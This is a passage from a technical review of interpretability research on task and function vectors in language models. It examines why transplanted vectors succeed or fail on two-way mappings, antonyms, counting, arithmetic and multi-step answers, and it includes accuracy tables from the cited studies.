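The group reproduced task vectors in small linear transformers, where the transplant did about as well as one ordinary demonstration. But that test used only hidden matrices of rank one, so every answer lies along the same line and a single demonstration is enough to reveal the direction. The experiment supports the idea that an arrow's state can act as a demonstration, but it didn't test mappings of higher rank.

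LLaMA isn't restricted in this way because it learned the alphabet during training, so the vector only has to select a mapping the model already has. This also fits the observation that the two-way vector gives the right letter in the wrong case. The model gets the letter from the query and its own knowledge, and only the choice of case is unsettled. The rank-one argument might still describe that choice, but we would then need another reason why the limit doesn't apply to the letters.

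The LLaMA 13B results allow a rough test of the conjecture without the linear model. If a vector acts like one demonstration, the model should be about as accurate on a zero-shot prompt with the vector as on a prompt with one demonstration. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Category | No help | Vector alone | 1 demonstration | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 6.9 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 78.8 | 86.2 | 84.8 |
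| Algorithmic | 15.6 | 86.2 | 73.7 | 85.1 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| Translation | 7.0 | 73.5 | 57.8 | 75.7 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| Linguistic | 12.4 | 85.2 | 56.2 | 76.8 | 84.0 | 88.9 |
| Two-way | 8.3 | 50.7 | 44.8 | 56.5 | 62.2 | 67.2 |

The vector performs about as well as one demonstration on knowledge tasks, between one and two on translation and two-way tasks, and more than three on linguistic tasks such as plurals. The linguistic result doesn't refute the conjecture, because a blend of ten pairs could well be more informative than one randomly chosen pair. But if a "representative" demonstration may be as good as anywhere from one to more than three ordinary ones, the conjecture predicts little about accuracy. It fits best on knowledge tasks, where the vector and one demonstration are within two points of each other on both LLaMA 13B and Pythia 12B. On two-way tasks, the vector beats one demonstration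 by six points on LLaMA 13B and by less than one on Pythia 12B.

Scores near 50% might also have a much simpler explanation. Every task vector is extracted from a prompt that ends in its own query. If that query was "D", the state of the last arrow may already contain the choice of lower case. Inserted after "f", the vector would then push the model towards "f" instead of "F", and it would be right only when the new query came from the same side as the old one. Hendel and colleagues used a dummy query to keep the answer out of the vector, but the vector can still contain the direction of the mapping.

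The two explanations imply different results for individual queries. If the vector contains a direction, accuracy on letter case should be close to 1 when the old and new queries come from the same side and close to 0 otherwise. If the vector contains a blend, accuracy shouldn't depend on which side the old query came from. The group reports only overall accuracy, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

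Yang et al. (2026), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, found that a task vector's effect passes through the later layers in a largely linear way. Early vectors rotate towards directions that favour the relevant labels, and later ones mostly change in size. This makes it more reasonable to apply conclusions from linear models to real ones. But the finding concerns the path from the vector to the output, while a rank limit concerns how the output depends on the query, which could still be highly nonlinear.

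*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* proves a related limit for small transformers. If their hidden states stay within the span of the known task vectors, their predictions can't vary in more dimensions than that span has. Both results rule out certain tasks for a model limited to a restricted set of states, but neither shows that a large language model is so limited on a task as simple as switching case.

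Perhaps more importantly, the demonstrations must affect queries differently, pushing the model towards upper case for "f" and towards lower case for "F". Kwon and colleagues got better classification results by letting the inserted vector depend on the query, which suggests that a fixed vector limits performance even on ordinary tasks. On a two-way mapping, a fixed vector can succeed only if it triggers an operation that determines the direction from the query. Two tasks in the Ohio State group's experiment suggest that this is possible.

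### Are antonyms and copying special cases?

The vector recovered 98% of few-shot accuracy on copying and 88% on antonyms. The group counts these results as support for the theory because the proof allows exactly two exceptions, $y = x$, which is copying, and $y = -x$, which would be antonyms.

Antonyms fit only if a model represents "cold" as the exact negative of "hot". The group assumes this without measuring it, and it seems unlikely. Both words are adjectives that describe temperature and appear in nearly the same sentences, so their hidden states should have a lot in common. Even if each pair were exact opposites, one rank-one matrix could flip only the pairs that lie along a single line, so "hot", "tall" and "fast" would all have to be multiples of the same vector. Copying has the same problem, since a rank-one matrix can copy only multiples of one vector, but the transplant worked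 on the whole alphabet.

A simpler explanation for both exceptions is that the vector never has to choose a direction, because the instruction "give the opposite" is the same for "hot" and "cold", and so is the instruction to repeat a letter. This would make antonyms a two-way mapping in form only. But "switch the case" is also a single instruction that works in both directions, and LLaMA 7B follows it perfectly with demonstrations. Perhaps the model has a ready-made operation for opposites but works out the change of case from the examples each time, though nobody has tested this.

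Todd and colleagues used antonyms to argue for a different conclusion. Older language models represented each word by one fixed vector, and researchers found that adding the same offset often turned one kind of word into another, such as a country into its capital. A function vector might be nothing more than an offset of this kind. If $v$ were the offset for antonyms, then

$$\text{hot} + v = \text{cold}, \qquad \text{cold} + v = \text{hot}$$

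If the same offset $v$ turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", then hot $+\ v =$ cold and cold $+\ v =$ hot. Adding these equations gives $2v = 0$, so the offset would be zero and the two words would have the same vector. Yet with one antonym function vector, GPT-J answered 48.2% of zero-shot prompts correctly.

The same argument applies to longer cycles. Adding a "next day" offset seven times would have to lead back to the starting day, so the offset would have to be zero. Todd and colleagues tested a "next item" and a "previous item" task on days, months, letters, numbers and Roman numerals. Given "Sunday", GPT-J repeats "Sunday" without a vector, but answers "Monday" with the next-item vector and "Saturday" with the previous-item vector. It also goes from December to January and from "z" to "a". The vectors clearly improved accuracy on both tasks in GPT-J and in all three sizes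 of Llama 2. But those accuracies include numbers, which don't form a cycle, so the evidence for wrapping around comes from a handful of printed examples.

The two arguments are compatible on antonyms alone, because Todd and colleagues rule out adding a fixed vector to a word, while the Ohio State group proposes multiplying the word by a matrix. No single offset turns both $x$ into $-x$ and $-x$ into $x$, but the matrix $-xx^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$ does.

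A rank-one matrix can't send each day of the week to the next if the days have different vectors, although GPT-J with a function vector can get from Sunday to Monday. Suppose such a matrix existed. Every day would be one of its outputs, so all seven would lie on the same line, and each step would multiply by the same number $c$. Seven steps lead back to the start, so $c^7 = 1$. The only real solution is $c = 1$, which would give all seven days the same vector.

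The Ohio State group's conjecture is about task vectors, and it might not extend to function vectors, which combine many prompts and leave the query's own state in place. If it does, the rank-one limit can't fully explain the results. The account that fits both sets of results is Todd and colleagues', in which the vector triggers a nonlinear operation in later layers. On that account, the vector works for antonyms because the model has an operation for opposites, and this success isn't evidence that words and their antonyms are exact negatives.

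### Does inserting more vectors help?

In the linear model, the remedy for too few demonstrations is simply to provide more of them. Take the vector from the letter-case example, with weights of ¾ and ¼, and add a second one with the weights the other way round. The two estimates add up to

$$\frac{1}{16}\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\9&3\end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{16}\begin{pmatrix}3&9\\1&3\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{8}\begin{pmatrix}3&5\\5&3\end{pmatrix}$$

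which turns "a" into (3, 5)/8 and "A" into (5, 3)/8. Both answers now favour the right case. The two blends have to differ for this to work, since two copies of the same blend would still give a matrix of rank one.

The Ohio State group tested this on real models. A prompt with $N$ demonstrations contains $N+1$ arrows, including the one after the query. They extracted $N+1$ task vectors from separate ten-demonstration prompts and replaced each arrow's state with one of them, all at the same layer. For comparison, they ran the same prompts with a vector at only the last arrow and with no vector. They drew 50 test prompts per task, repeated the experiment five times and reported accuracy at the best layer. These are the average accuracies on the two-way tasks for LLaMA 13B, in percent.

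| Demonstrations in the prompt | No vector | Vector at the last arrow | Vector at every arrow | Gain from the extra vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8 | 60.4 | 61.8 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 62.4 | 64.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 68.1 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 72.5 | 2.1 |

The extra vectors probably help, but very little. They add one to two points, about as much as the scores varied between runs, and less than one point on Pythia 12B. All eight comparisons show a gain, though, which would happen by chance only once in 256 times if the extra vectors had no effect and the comparisons were independent.

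The gain from using vectors at every arrow also isn't specific to two-way tasks. On LLaMA 13B, knowledge and algorithmic tasks gained nearly as much, up to 1.8 points of accuracy, while accuracy fell slightly in six of the eight comparisons on translation and linguistic tasks. If a shortage of demonstrations were the main obstacle to two-way mappings, two-way tasks should have gained far more than the rest.

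The group attributes the modest gain to real models relying mostly on the last arrow, the only one that comes after all the demonstrations and can therefore draw on the whole prompt. In the linear model, every arrow can draw on the whole prompt, and all have equal influence. Hendel and colleagues' experiment with conflicting tasks supports this explanation, since a vector at the last arrow was usually enough to override the demonstrations. But if the earlier arrows barely function as demonstrations in a real model, inserting vectors there is a weak test of the theory, and the linear model misses something important about how real models use the prompt.

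The prompts in this experiment also contained real demonstrations, which already show both directions when there are enough of them. A more informative test would insert several different vectors into a prompt with no demonstrations and check whether the two-way score rises well above 50%. Other methods do use several vectors. For example, Tikhonov and colleagues trace complex tasks to separate vectors for their subtasks, but those vectors guide different parts of an answer. Switching the case of one letter has only one part, so the extra vectors would have to act together on a single choice, and a gain of two points is little evidence that they do.

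## What happens when a task needs counting, arithmetic or several steps?

Counting and arithmetic are algorithmic tasks, but that label is a poor guide to where task vectors fail. With only a vector, LLaMA 13B scored 86% on the algorithmic tasks in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, the highest of the five categories. Each of those tasks, such as giving the next letter or the last item of a list, only requires the model to copy one item or recall one fact about a letter. Vectors start to fail when the model has to combine several parts of the query, or apply one operation to the result of another.

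### Why is counting harder than finding?

Li and colleagues tested 14 short tasks on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Some tasks use the same kind of three-word list with different questions, so we can compare those that need counting with those that don't.

| Task | Example | Hard to transfer on Gemma 3? |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the fruit | lime, parrot, buffalo → lime | No |
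| Give the fruit's position | pear, coyote, capybara → first | No |
| Count the fruits | lime, newt, bunny → one | Yes |

The same pattern holds for lists with colours. All these tasks require the model to tell fruits or colours from other words, so recognizing them can't be the obstacle. The model only has to find one matching word to pick out a fruit or give its position, while counting requires it to check every word and add up the results.

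As before, a task is "hard to transfer" if recovery is below one half at every model size. Li and colleagues extracted vectors from prompts with up to 32 demonstrations. On the 12 other tasks, accuracy with the transplant rose roughly in step with few-shot accuracy, so recovery stayed fairly stable. On the two counting tasks, few-shot accuracy rose a lot with more demonstrations, but accuracy with the transplant didn't rise as much, and recovery was still below one half at 32. Even this recovery may overstate how much of the task the vector captures. If the answers were spread evenly over three numbers, a vector that only made the model answer with a small number would be right a third of the time.

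Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights also failed to transfer the two counting tasks. They failed on two other tasks as well, English-to-French translation and choosing the first of five words, though choosing the first word is very simple. Both of these tasks transferred on Gemma 3. Only the counting failures appeared in both model families.

The word-length task, which asks for the number of letters in a word ("negotiate → 9"), is an apparent exception because it wasn't hard to transfer on either model family. However, the model receives a word as one or a few tokens, not as separate letters, so it probably learned many words' lengths as facts. In that case, the vector only has to trigger a lookup, as it does for capital cities.

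Li and colleagues offer two explanations. Counting may require the model to track an intermediate result, such as a running count, and the model may not condense this process into the state of one token. Alternatively, the vector may contain the right information, but inserting it may not restart the process. Only the first explanation implies that the model has no compact vector for counting.

The order in which the model reads the prompt suggests how both could happen. In a few-shot prompt, the list "snake, gold, indigo" comes after demonstrations that count colours, so the hidden state for "indigo" could already record that it is the second colour. In a zero-shot prompt, nothing before the list indicates that colours matter, and a vector inserted at the last token, halfway through the layers, doesn't change the states of the list words. The remaining layers would have to do all the counting.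 This is a guess, but it would explain why the vector still works for finding a fruit in a zero-shot prompt, since "lime" is likely to have a state that marks it as a fruit in any prompt.

Another possibility is that a task vector erases part of the count when it overwrites the last token's state. But function vectors, which only add to that state, didn't solve the counting tasks on Qwen3 either. The models don't seem to have trouble identifying the tasks. A simple classifier could tell from the hidden state of almost any formatting token, such as the "Q" before each query, which of the 14 tasks a prompt demonstrated. The classifier may have relied partly on differences in vocabulary, though it also did well on nine list tasks that share a vocabulary. (Counting wasn't among the nine.)

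### Can one vector trigger two steps?

Todd and colleagues tested tasks that select an item and then change it. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", for instance, the model must answer "Paris", the capital of the last country. They compared two vectors for each task. One is the ordinary function vector, extracted from demonstrations of the whole task. The other is a sum of vectors for simpler tasks:

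$$v^{*}_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

In this example, the three vectors on the right make the model answer "France", "Rome" and "Italy". The sum works if a function vector is made of one part $p$ for the position and another part $o$ for the operation. Then

$$(p_{\text{last}} + o_{\text{copy}}) + (p_{\text{first}} + o_{\text{capital}}) - (p_{\text{first}} + o_{\text{copy}}) = p_{\text{last}} + o_{\text{capital}}$$

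which is the vector for the full task. If the parts added up exactly, the summed and extracted vectors would be identical and equally accurate. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-J and the largest Llama 2 on all queries, including those that the model gets wrong with demonstrations.

| Operation on the last item | GPT-J: demonstrations | GPT-J: extracted vector | GPT-J: summed vector | Llama 2 70B: demonstrations | Llama 2 70B: extracted vector | Llama 2 70B: summed vector |
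|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Capitalize the word | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Country's capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Capitalize the first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
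| Company that makes a product | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

On GPT-J, the accuracy for the past tense of the last word in a list is 0.89 from demonstrations and 0.18 from the extracted vector. The vector for the past tense of a single word is just as weak on this model, so the list may not be the cause. We can measure the effect of the list by comparing recovery on single words with recovery on the last word of a list.

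| Operation | GPT-J recovery, single word | GPT-J recovery, last word of a list |
|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 83% | 47% |
| Capitalize the word | 71% | 70% |
| Antonym | 48% | 8% |
| Plural | 47% | 31% |
| English to French | 45% | 36% |
| Past tense | 20% | 20% |

The comparison is rough, because the single-word figures cover only the queries that GPT-J answers correctly with demonstrations. Still, having to select the last word doesn't seem to reduce accuracy for capitalization and the past tense, but seems to reduce it a lot for antonyms and capital cities.

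The larger model closes some of these gaps. Recovery on the past tense rises from 23% on Llama 2 13B to 95% on Llama 2 70B, so the task alone can't explain GPT-J's limits. But recovery on translation falls from 43% to 15%. Llama 2 70B's French vector was also weak on single words, which suggests that the list isn't the main problem there.

For GPT-J, the summed vector beats the extracted one on seven of the eight tasks, though only by one point on plurals. On capitals, the summed vector reaches 0.60, nearly twice the model's few-shot accuracy. Recovery scores normally use few-shot accuracy as the upper limit on what a vector can be expected to restore, but the summed vector exceeds it here. GPT-J can name the capital of the last country more often than its few-shot answers suggest, so a prompt that demonstrates both steps at once must elicit this ability poorly. The extracted vector comes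 from such prompts, which may be why it does worse.

The summed vectors work better on some models than on others. On Llama 2 13B, the summed vector for capitals scores 0.37, compared with 0.73 for the extracted one. The sums also do worse on antonyms and translation. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the sums match or beat the extracted vectors on all eight tasks. The results on this larger model support Todd and colleagues' suggestion that selecting a word and transforming it rely on different mechanisms, and that one vector can trigger both.

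Even so, these tasks may require less intermediate work than their descriptions suggest. The last country is already in the query, so an attention head only has to read it from the right place, but the number of colours in a list isn't written in the query.

### How can a vector carry a number?

Arithmetic lets researchers test whether a vector can encode a quantity as well as an operation. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, used a task called add-$k$. In the prompt "12 → 19, 40 → 47, 5 →", for example, $k$ is 7, so the right answer is 12. The inputs range from 1 to 100 and $k$ from 1 to 30. The query alone gives no information about $k$, so the model can't rely on associations like the one between a country and its capital.

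With five demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B is right 87% of the time. Hu and colleagues first built function vectors with Todd and colleagues' method, choosing heads by their average indirect effect. The ten top-ranked heads gave an accuracy of only 0.05 on zero-shot prompts. They then let an optimizer choose the heads. It gave each of the model's 1,024 heads a weight $c_h$ between 0 and 1 and minimized

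$$\mathbb{E}_{k,x}\big[\ell(x,\,x+k;\,v_k(c))\big] + \lambda \sum_h c_h, \qquad v_k(c) = \sum_h c_h\, h_k$$

where $h_k$ is the average output of head $h$ on prompts that demonstrate adding $k$, and $\ell$ is the model's error when it has to produce $x+k$ from $x$ and the vector alone. The second term pushes unhelpful weights towards zero. After fitting on 25 values of $k$, only 33 heads had weights above 0.2. The same weights worked about as well for the five values of $k$ that the optimizer had not seen.

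Hu and colleagues suspected that many of these 33 heads only signal that the answer should be a number. To check, they replaced a head's output for a particular $k$ with its average over all 30 values of $k$, which keeps the format information but removes the information about $k$. They could do this to all but three heads without losing much accuracy.

| Source of the vector | Accuracy on zero-shot prompts |
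|---|---|
| 33 heads from the optimizer | 0.85 |
| The same 33 heads, with information about $k$ in only three | 0.79 |
| The same, with information about $k$ in only two | 0.61 |
| The same, with information about $k$ in only one | 0.21 |
| 33 heads with the highest average indirect effect | 0.31 |
| 10 heads with the highest average indirect effect | 0.05 |

So three heads carry most of the information about the operand $k$, and recovery is 0.79 / 0.87, or about 91%. The other 30 heads still contribute the part that all values of $k$ share. With demonstrations in the prompt, replacing the three heads' outputs with their averages cut accuracy from 0.87 to 0.43, while doing the same to random sets of three other heads hardly changed it. The model therefore uses these three heads when it learns the task from a prompt. It must also have other ways of finding $k$, because 0.43 is far better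 than guessing among 30 values.

Each of the three heads stores $k$ in a six-dimensional space. Restricting their outputs to these dimensions lowered accuracy only from 0.79 to 0.76. Hu and colleagues found that the six coordinates rise and fall like waves as $k$ increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. Together, such waves can identify a number. If $k = 17$, for example, the wave with period 2 shows that $k$ is odd, and the wave with period 5 shows that it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Only numbers ending in 7 fit both, and the waves with periods 25 and 50 distinguish 17 from 7 and 27. In similar work on a Llama model, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) located the input and the offset for shifts of months, weekdays and hours in spaces of 8 to 16 dimensions.

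The heads collect this information from the answers in the demonstrations. When Hu and colleagues mixed demonstrations with different values of $k$, the signal at each answer reflected the difference between that answer and its input. In ordinary prompts, the errors in signals from different demonstrations tended to have opposite directions. Adding the signals cancels some of these errors, which Hu and colleagues interpret as self-correction.

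These results show that a single vector can carry an argument for a calculation, and that later layers add this argument to a number they get from the query. If Hu and colleagues had stopped at the original recipe's result of 0.05, in-context addition would have looked like a task without a compact vector.

### What if the second step needs the result of the first?

Adding $k$ to a number in the query is a single operation. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied off-by-one addition, which has an intermediate result. The prompt contains false sums such as "4+3=8" and "3+2=6", so the model should answer "1+0=" with 2. It has to add the two numbers and then add 1 to the sum. The task is unlikely to be common in training data, but all six models in the study learned it to some extent, and Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight demonstrations.

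Ye and colleagues traced the extra 1 through Gemma 2 9B in three stages:

1. At the equals sign of a demonstration such as "1+1=3", the model has already prepared the ordinary answer, 2. When it reads the 3, a group of attention heads that look back at the previous token records the mismatch.
2. At the equals sign of the query, other heads read these records and write the instruction to add 1. Ye and colleagues call them function induction heads.
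3. Heads in the last two layers combine this information into the final answer.

With 16 demonstrations, the model answered 86% of the queries correctly. Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the six main function induction heads with their outputs on prompts containing ordinary sums, and the model went back to ordinary addition on every query. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect, so the six main heads are necessary for the second step.

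In an experiment closer to a transplant, Ye and colleagues ran the model on prompts that show only copying, such as "2=2" followed by "3=", and added the outputs of nine heads. Together, these outputs raised the score of the next number up, here 4. If $x$ is the number to be copied, one head raised the score of $x+1$, another lowered the score of $x$, and a third favoured all digits above $x$. Ye and colleagues report changes in the digits' scores, not how often the model answered correctly. The copying prompt contains no sum, so the experiment transplants only the second step, adding one. It does not show that one vector could make a model perform the whole of off-by-one addition.

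The position of the heads suggests why the usual procedure might miss them. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, while all the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues found are before layer 20. Adding 1 to a sum only makes sense once the model has the sum, which apparently happens late. A vector added a third of the way up would have to start both operations in the right order, whereas the heads that Ye and colleagues found act on a result the model already has.

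Removing the same six heads also hurt performance on other tasks that end with a shift. In one, the model had to answer a multiple-choice question with the letter after the correct one. Another was a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The model kept some of its accuracy on both tasks without the six heads, so other heads must contribute.

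Addition in base 8, where digits run from 0 to 7, is the most revealing case. For many two-digit sums, the right answer is the ordinary sum, plus 2 if the last digits add up to 8 or more. So "25+16" gives 43 instead of 41, but "60+16" is 76 in both systems. Ye and colleagues gave 32 demonstrations to Gemma 2 9B and sorted the queries by how much the ordinary sum had to change.

| Required change to the ordinary sum | Example in base 8 | Model makes the right change |
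|---|---|---|
| None | 60+16=76 | 93% |
| Both digits | 13+35=50 | 16% |
| Last digit only | 25+16=43 | 14% |

In base-8 addition, the model mostly gives the ordinary base-10 sum, whether or not it needs changing. It can learn to add 2 to every sum, but not to add 2 only when needed. The two-way mappings also required the model to choose an operation based on the query. On letter case, however, LLaMA 7B could do this from demonstrations, and only the function vector failed. In base 8 the model itself fails, so there is little for a function vector to capture.

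Models can still hold intermediate results in longer calculations. In *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues isolated representations of partial sums in four open models on tasks with three numbers. They analysed ordinary few-shot prompts, so their results don't show whether a transplanted vector can make a model compute such sums.

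### Can models learn ordering relations from examples?

Weak performance from demonstrations is also the main problem in *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation* (Dutta, Ansari and Das, 2025), which tests whether models can learn an ordering relation from example pairs of numbers and apply it to new pairs. For "less than", a prompt might list 1 < 2, 2 < 3 and so on up to 19 < 20, then ask about pairs with numbers up to 30. The model has to infer that the relation carries over from one pair to the next, so that 3 < 27 follows from a chain of smaller steps. For divisibility, the chains branch, since 2 divides both 4 and 6 but 4 doesn't divide 6.

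Four of the five open models, among them Llama 3 and Gemma 2, mostly failed to learn "less than". More demonstrations, up to 150, either made no difference or slightly lowered accuracy. On divisibility, several models improved with more demonstrations for a while, then levelled off. GPT-3.5 Turbo did well on "less than" from the start, but much worse when the same numbers were in binary. Dutta and colleagues ran compressed versions of the open models, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores don't show what current models can learn.

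They explain the plateau with a theorem. If each demonstration acts on the model like a matrix of rank one, then the combined effect of $k$ demonstrations is

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (W_V x_i)(W_K x_i)^\top, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(\Delta W) \le \min(k, d)$$

where $W_V$ and $W_K$ are matrices of weights in the attention mechanism and $d$ is the length of the hidden states. Beyond $d$ demonstrations, new ones can't raise the rank. In a small transformer with $d = 16$, performance did level off at about 16 demonstrations. But $d$ is 4,096 in Llama 3 8B, and the models stopped improving after 150 demonstrations at most. The bound is true, but it is far too high to explain the plateau in these models.

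Dutta and colleagues also examined task vectors, but only their geometry. They extracted the hidden state of the arrow after the query from prompts with 10 to 100 demonstrations and plotted these states with t-SNE, which draws long vectors as points on a plane. The points for each number of demonstrations formed separate groups when there were few demonstrations, but the groups overlapped from about 40 demonstrations for "less than" and beyond 60 for divisibility. They take the overlap as a sign that the model has stopped learning.

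This can't show whether a vector for "less than" would work in a zero-shot prompt, because it is not a transplant test. We should also expect overlap from a good task vector that has stabilized. On Gemma 3, Li and colleagues found that task vectors generally varied less as the number of demonstrations grew, including on tasks that transferred well. The drawings would look similar whether the model had fully learned the relation or failed to learn it.

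### Are extra steps the problem?

One vector can trigger several operations if the model has learned to run them together, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation. One vector gets Llama 2 70B to give the past tense of the last word in a list almost as reliably as ten demonstrations do. In the small transformers that Yang, Lin and colleagues trained to form task vectors, one vector was enough for $(ax+b) \bmod 1000$, which takes three operations.

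Weak few-shot performance accounts for more of the cases. It can explain base-8 addition and most of the results on ordering relations, and it probably contributes to GPT-J's failure on the antonym of the last word. It doesn't explain why GPT-J's vector for the plural of the last word scores 0.28 when demonstrations give 0.90, or why Gemma 3 keeps improving at counting with demonstrations while the vector doesn't.

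The need for an intermediate result fits the counting failures best, but off-by-one addition needs one too. The difference may be that a model already computes the sum when it reads "3+3=", so the heads that add 1 can act on an existing result, whereas nothing in "lime, newt, bunny" prompts the model to count fruits. On this view, a vector can modify a result that the model computes anyway, but is less effective when it has to start the computation at a token after the relevant words.

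The current evidence on counting comes from two tasks with three-word lists, which are too short to distinguish a failure to keep count from a failure to understand that the task is to count. Longer lists would help to separate the two. If the problem is keeping a running count, recovery should fall as the list grows from two words to ten, even where few-shot accuracy stays high. Recovery on finding the only fruit in a list should fall much less.

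## Can one vector guide a long answer or a series of different subtasks?

A counting task still has a one-word answer. Longer answers raise a separate problem, because a researcher inserts the vector at one token and the model computes a new hidden state for every token after it. Suppose the query is "fall, everybody, intact" and the right answer is "rise, nobody, broken". If the researcher inserts an antonym vector at the last token of the prompt, the model writes "rise". It then has to process "rise" and the comma after it without the vector inserted at either token. Todd and colleagues avoided this problem in their sentence experiments by adding the vector again at each new token.

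A vector inserted only once can still affect later words in two ways. The first is through attention. At a later token $t$, head $j$ in layer $\ell$ writes

$$a^{(t)}_{\ell j} = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha^{(t,s)}_{\ell j}\, W_{\ell j}\, h^{(s)}_{\ell-1}$$

where $\alpha^{(t,s)}_{\ell j}$ is the weight the head gives to token $s$, and $W_{\ell j}$ is a fixed matrix. If the researcher inserted the vector at token $p$ and layer $L$, only the term with $s = p$ contains it directly, and only in layers above $L$. Every new word adds another term that competes with this one. The second way is through the text. The model reads its own earlier answers, so a correct first word can make the second easier.

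Li and colleagues use the term "task scope" for how much of an answer one transplanted vector can guide.

### How far does one vector reach?

They tested ten tasks with multi-word answers and six "mixed" tasks, in which each item needs a different operation. Their prompts have "A:" before each answer, and they extracted and inserted the task vector at the colon, which serves the same purpose as the arrow in other studies. These are some of the tasks.

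| Type | Task | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Three antonyms | fall, everybody, intact | rise, nobody, broken |
| List | Leave out the colour | cat, black, pelican | cat, pelican |
| List | First and last word | white, house, wallet | white, wallet |
| List | Reverse the list | donut, sad, who | who, sad, donut |
| List | Move the first word to the end | piano, cougar, jackfruit | cougar, jackfruit, piano |
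| Mixed | Antonym, then company | opponent, iDisk | ally, Apple |
| Mixed | Antonym, capital, French translation | upper, Greece, artists | lower, Athens, artistes |

Li and colleagues scored each part of an answer separately. To compare accuracy across the parts, they used only queries that the model had answered completely correctly with eight demonstrations. A drop in accuracy on the second or third word therefore can't be due to queries the model is unable to answer.

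Accuracy with the vector was much lower on these tasks than on tasks with short answers, and it often fell from one output to the next. One insertion guided the whole answer on some of the repeated and list tasks, but only the first word on others. This limit was clearest in the mixed tasks, where the vector guided the first subtask and almost nothing else. The pattern was similar in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, and function vectors also produced it on Qwen3.

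Li and colleagues conclude that a vector's scope varies and tends to be small when an answer consists of subtasks with unrelated meanings. Another possible reading is that the vector always guides little more than the first output, and the model infers the rest from the text. Once the model has written "rise" after "fall, everybody, intact", the prompt contains the antonym pair "fall" and "rise", which is in effect a demonstration for the next two words. In the mixed task, by contrast, the model can't infer from "lower" what to do with "Greece".

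In some list tasks, the model can get even more help from the text itself. To move the first of five words to the end, the model starts with the second word, copies the rest of the list in order, and finishes with the first word. Induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, could do most of this without a vector, but they couldn't help in the same way with reversing a list. When the answer begins with the first word of the query, as in "white, wallet", even a correct first output may be simple copying.

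To tell the two readings apart, researchers could write the correct first answer into a zero-shot prompt, without inserting the vector, and check how often the model gets the second answer right. If the model did as well without the vector as with it, the vector would have guided only the first word.

There is slight evidence that task vectors contain information about the later items. In Gemma 3 27B, the vector for a single antonym is close to the vectors for three antonyms and for an antonym followed by other subtasks, but the three are distinguishable. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference could reflect the other words in the prompt or information about the later subtasks. Any such information isn't enough to make the model carry out those subtasks.

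### What happens at the commas?

If the vector at the colon guides only the first subtask, the model must get its instructions for the second from somewhere else. Li and colleagues tested the comma that separates one answer from the next. In the mixed tasks, they inserted one of two hidden states at the comma in a zero-shot prompt. Both came from prompts with eight demonstrations, one from the colon before the answer and the other from the matching comma in a demonstration, such as the comma between "lower" and "Athens". The table shows how often the model then gave the right answer.

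| Model | Next output, colon's state | Next output, matching comma's state | Remaining outputs, matching comma's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 45.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4% | 29.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.3% | 41.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.3% | 19.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 29.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4% | 24.8% | 1.6% |

Inserting the colon's state again just before the second answer restored almost nothing. If the vector had contained the whole task and only lost its influence as the answer went on, this should have helped. The colon's state could still contain the later subtasks in a form that the model can't use at that point. In the demonstrations, the colon always comes just before the first answer, so inserting its state at a comma may push the model to start over with the first subtask.

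The matching comma's state restored the next output in 20–46% of cases, depending on the model, and almost never restored the other outputs. So the model seems to prepare each subtask shortly before it's needed, with one state covering one subtask. Li and colleagues conclude that anyone who steers a model by changing its hidden states may need to intervene again at each boundary between subtasks.

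The accuracies of 20–46% are lower than task vectors achieve on the same subtasks alone. Li and colleagues suggest that the full representation of a subtask is spread over the colon and the comma. This is plausible, and inserting both states in the same run would test it. Qwen3's scores may also be lower because English-to-French translation is hard to transfer on Qwen3 even as a single task. But translation follows a comma in only two of the six mixed tasks, so it can explain only part of the gap.

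### How many vectors does a structured answer need?

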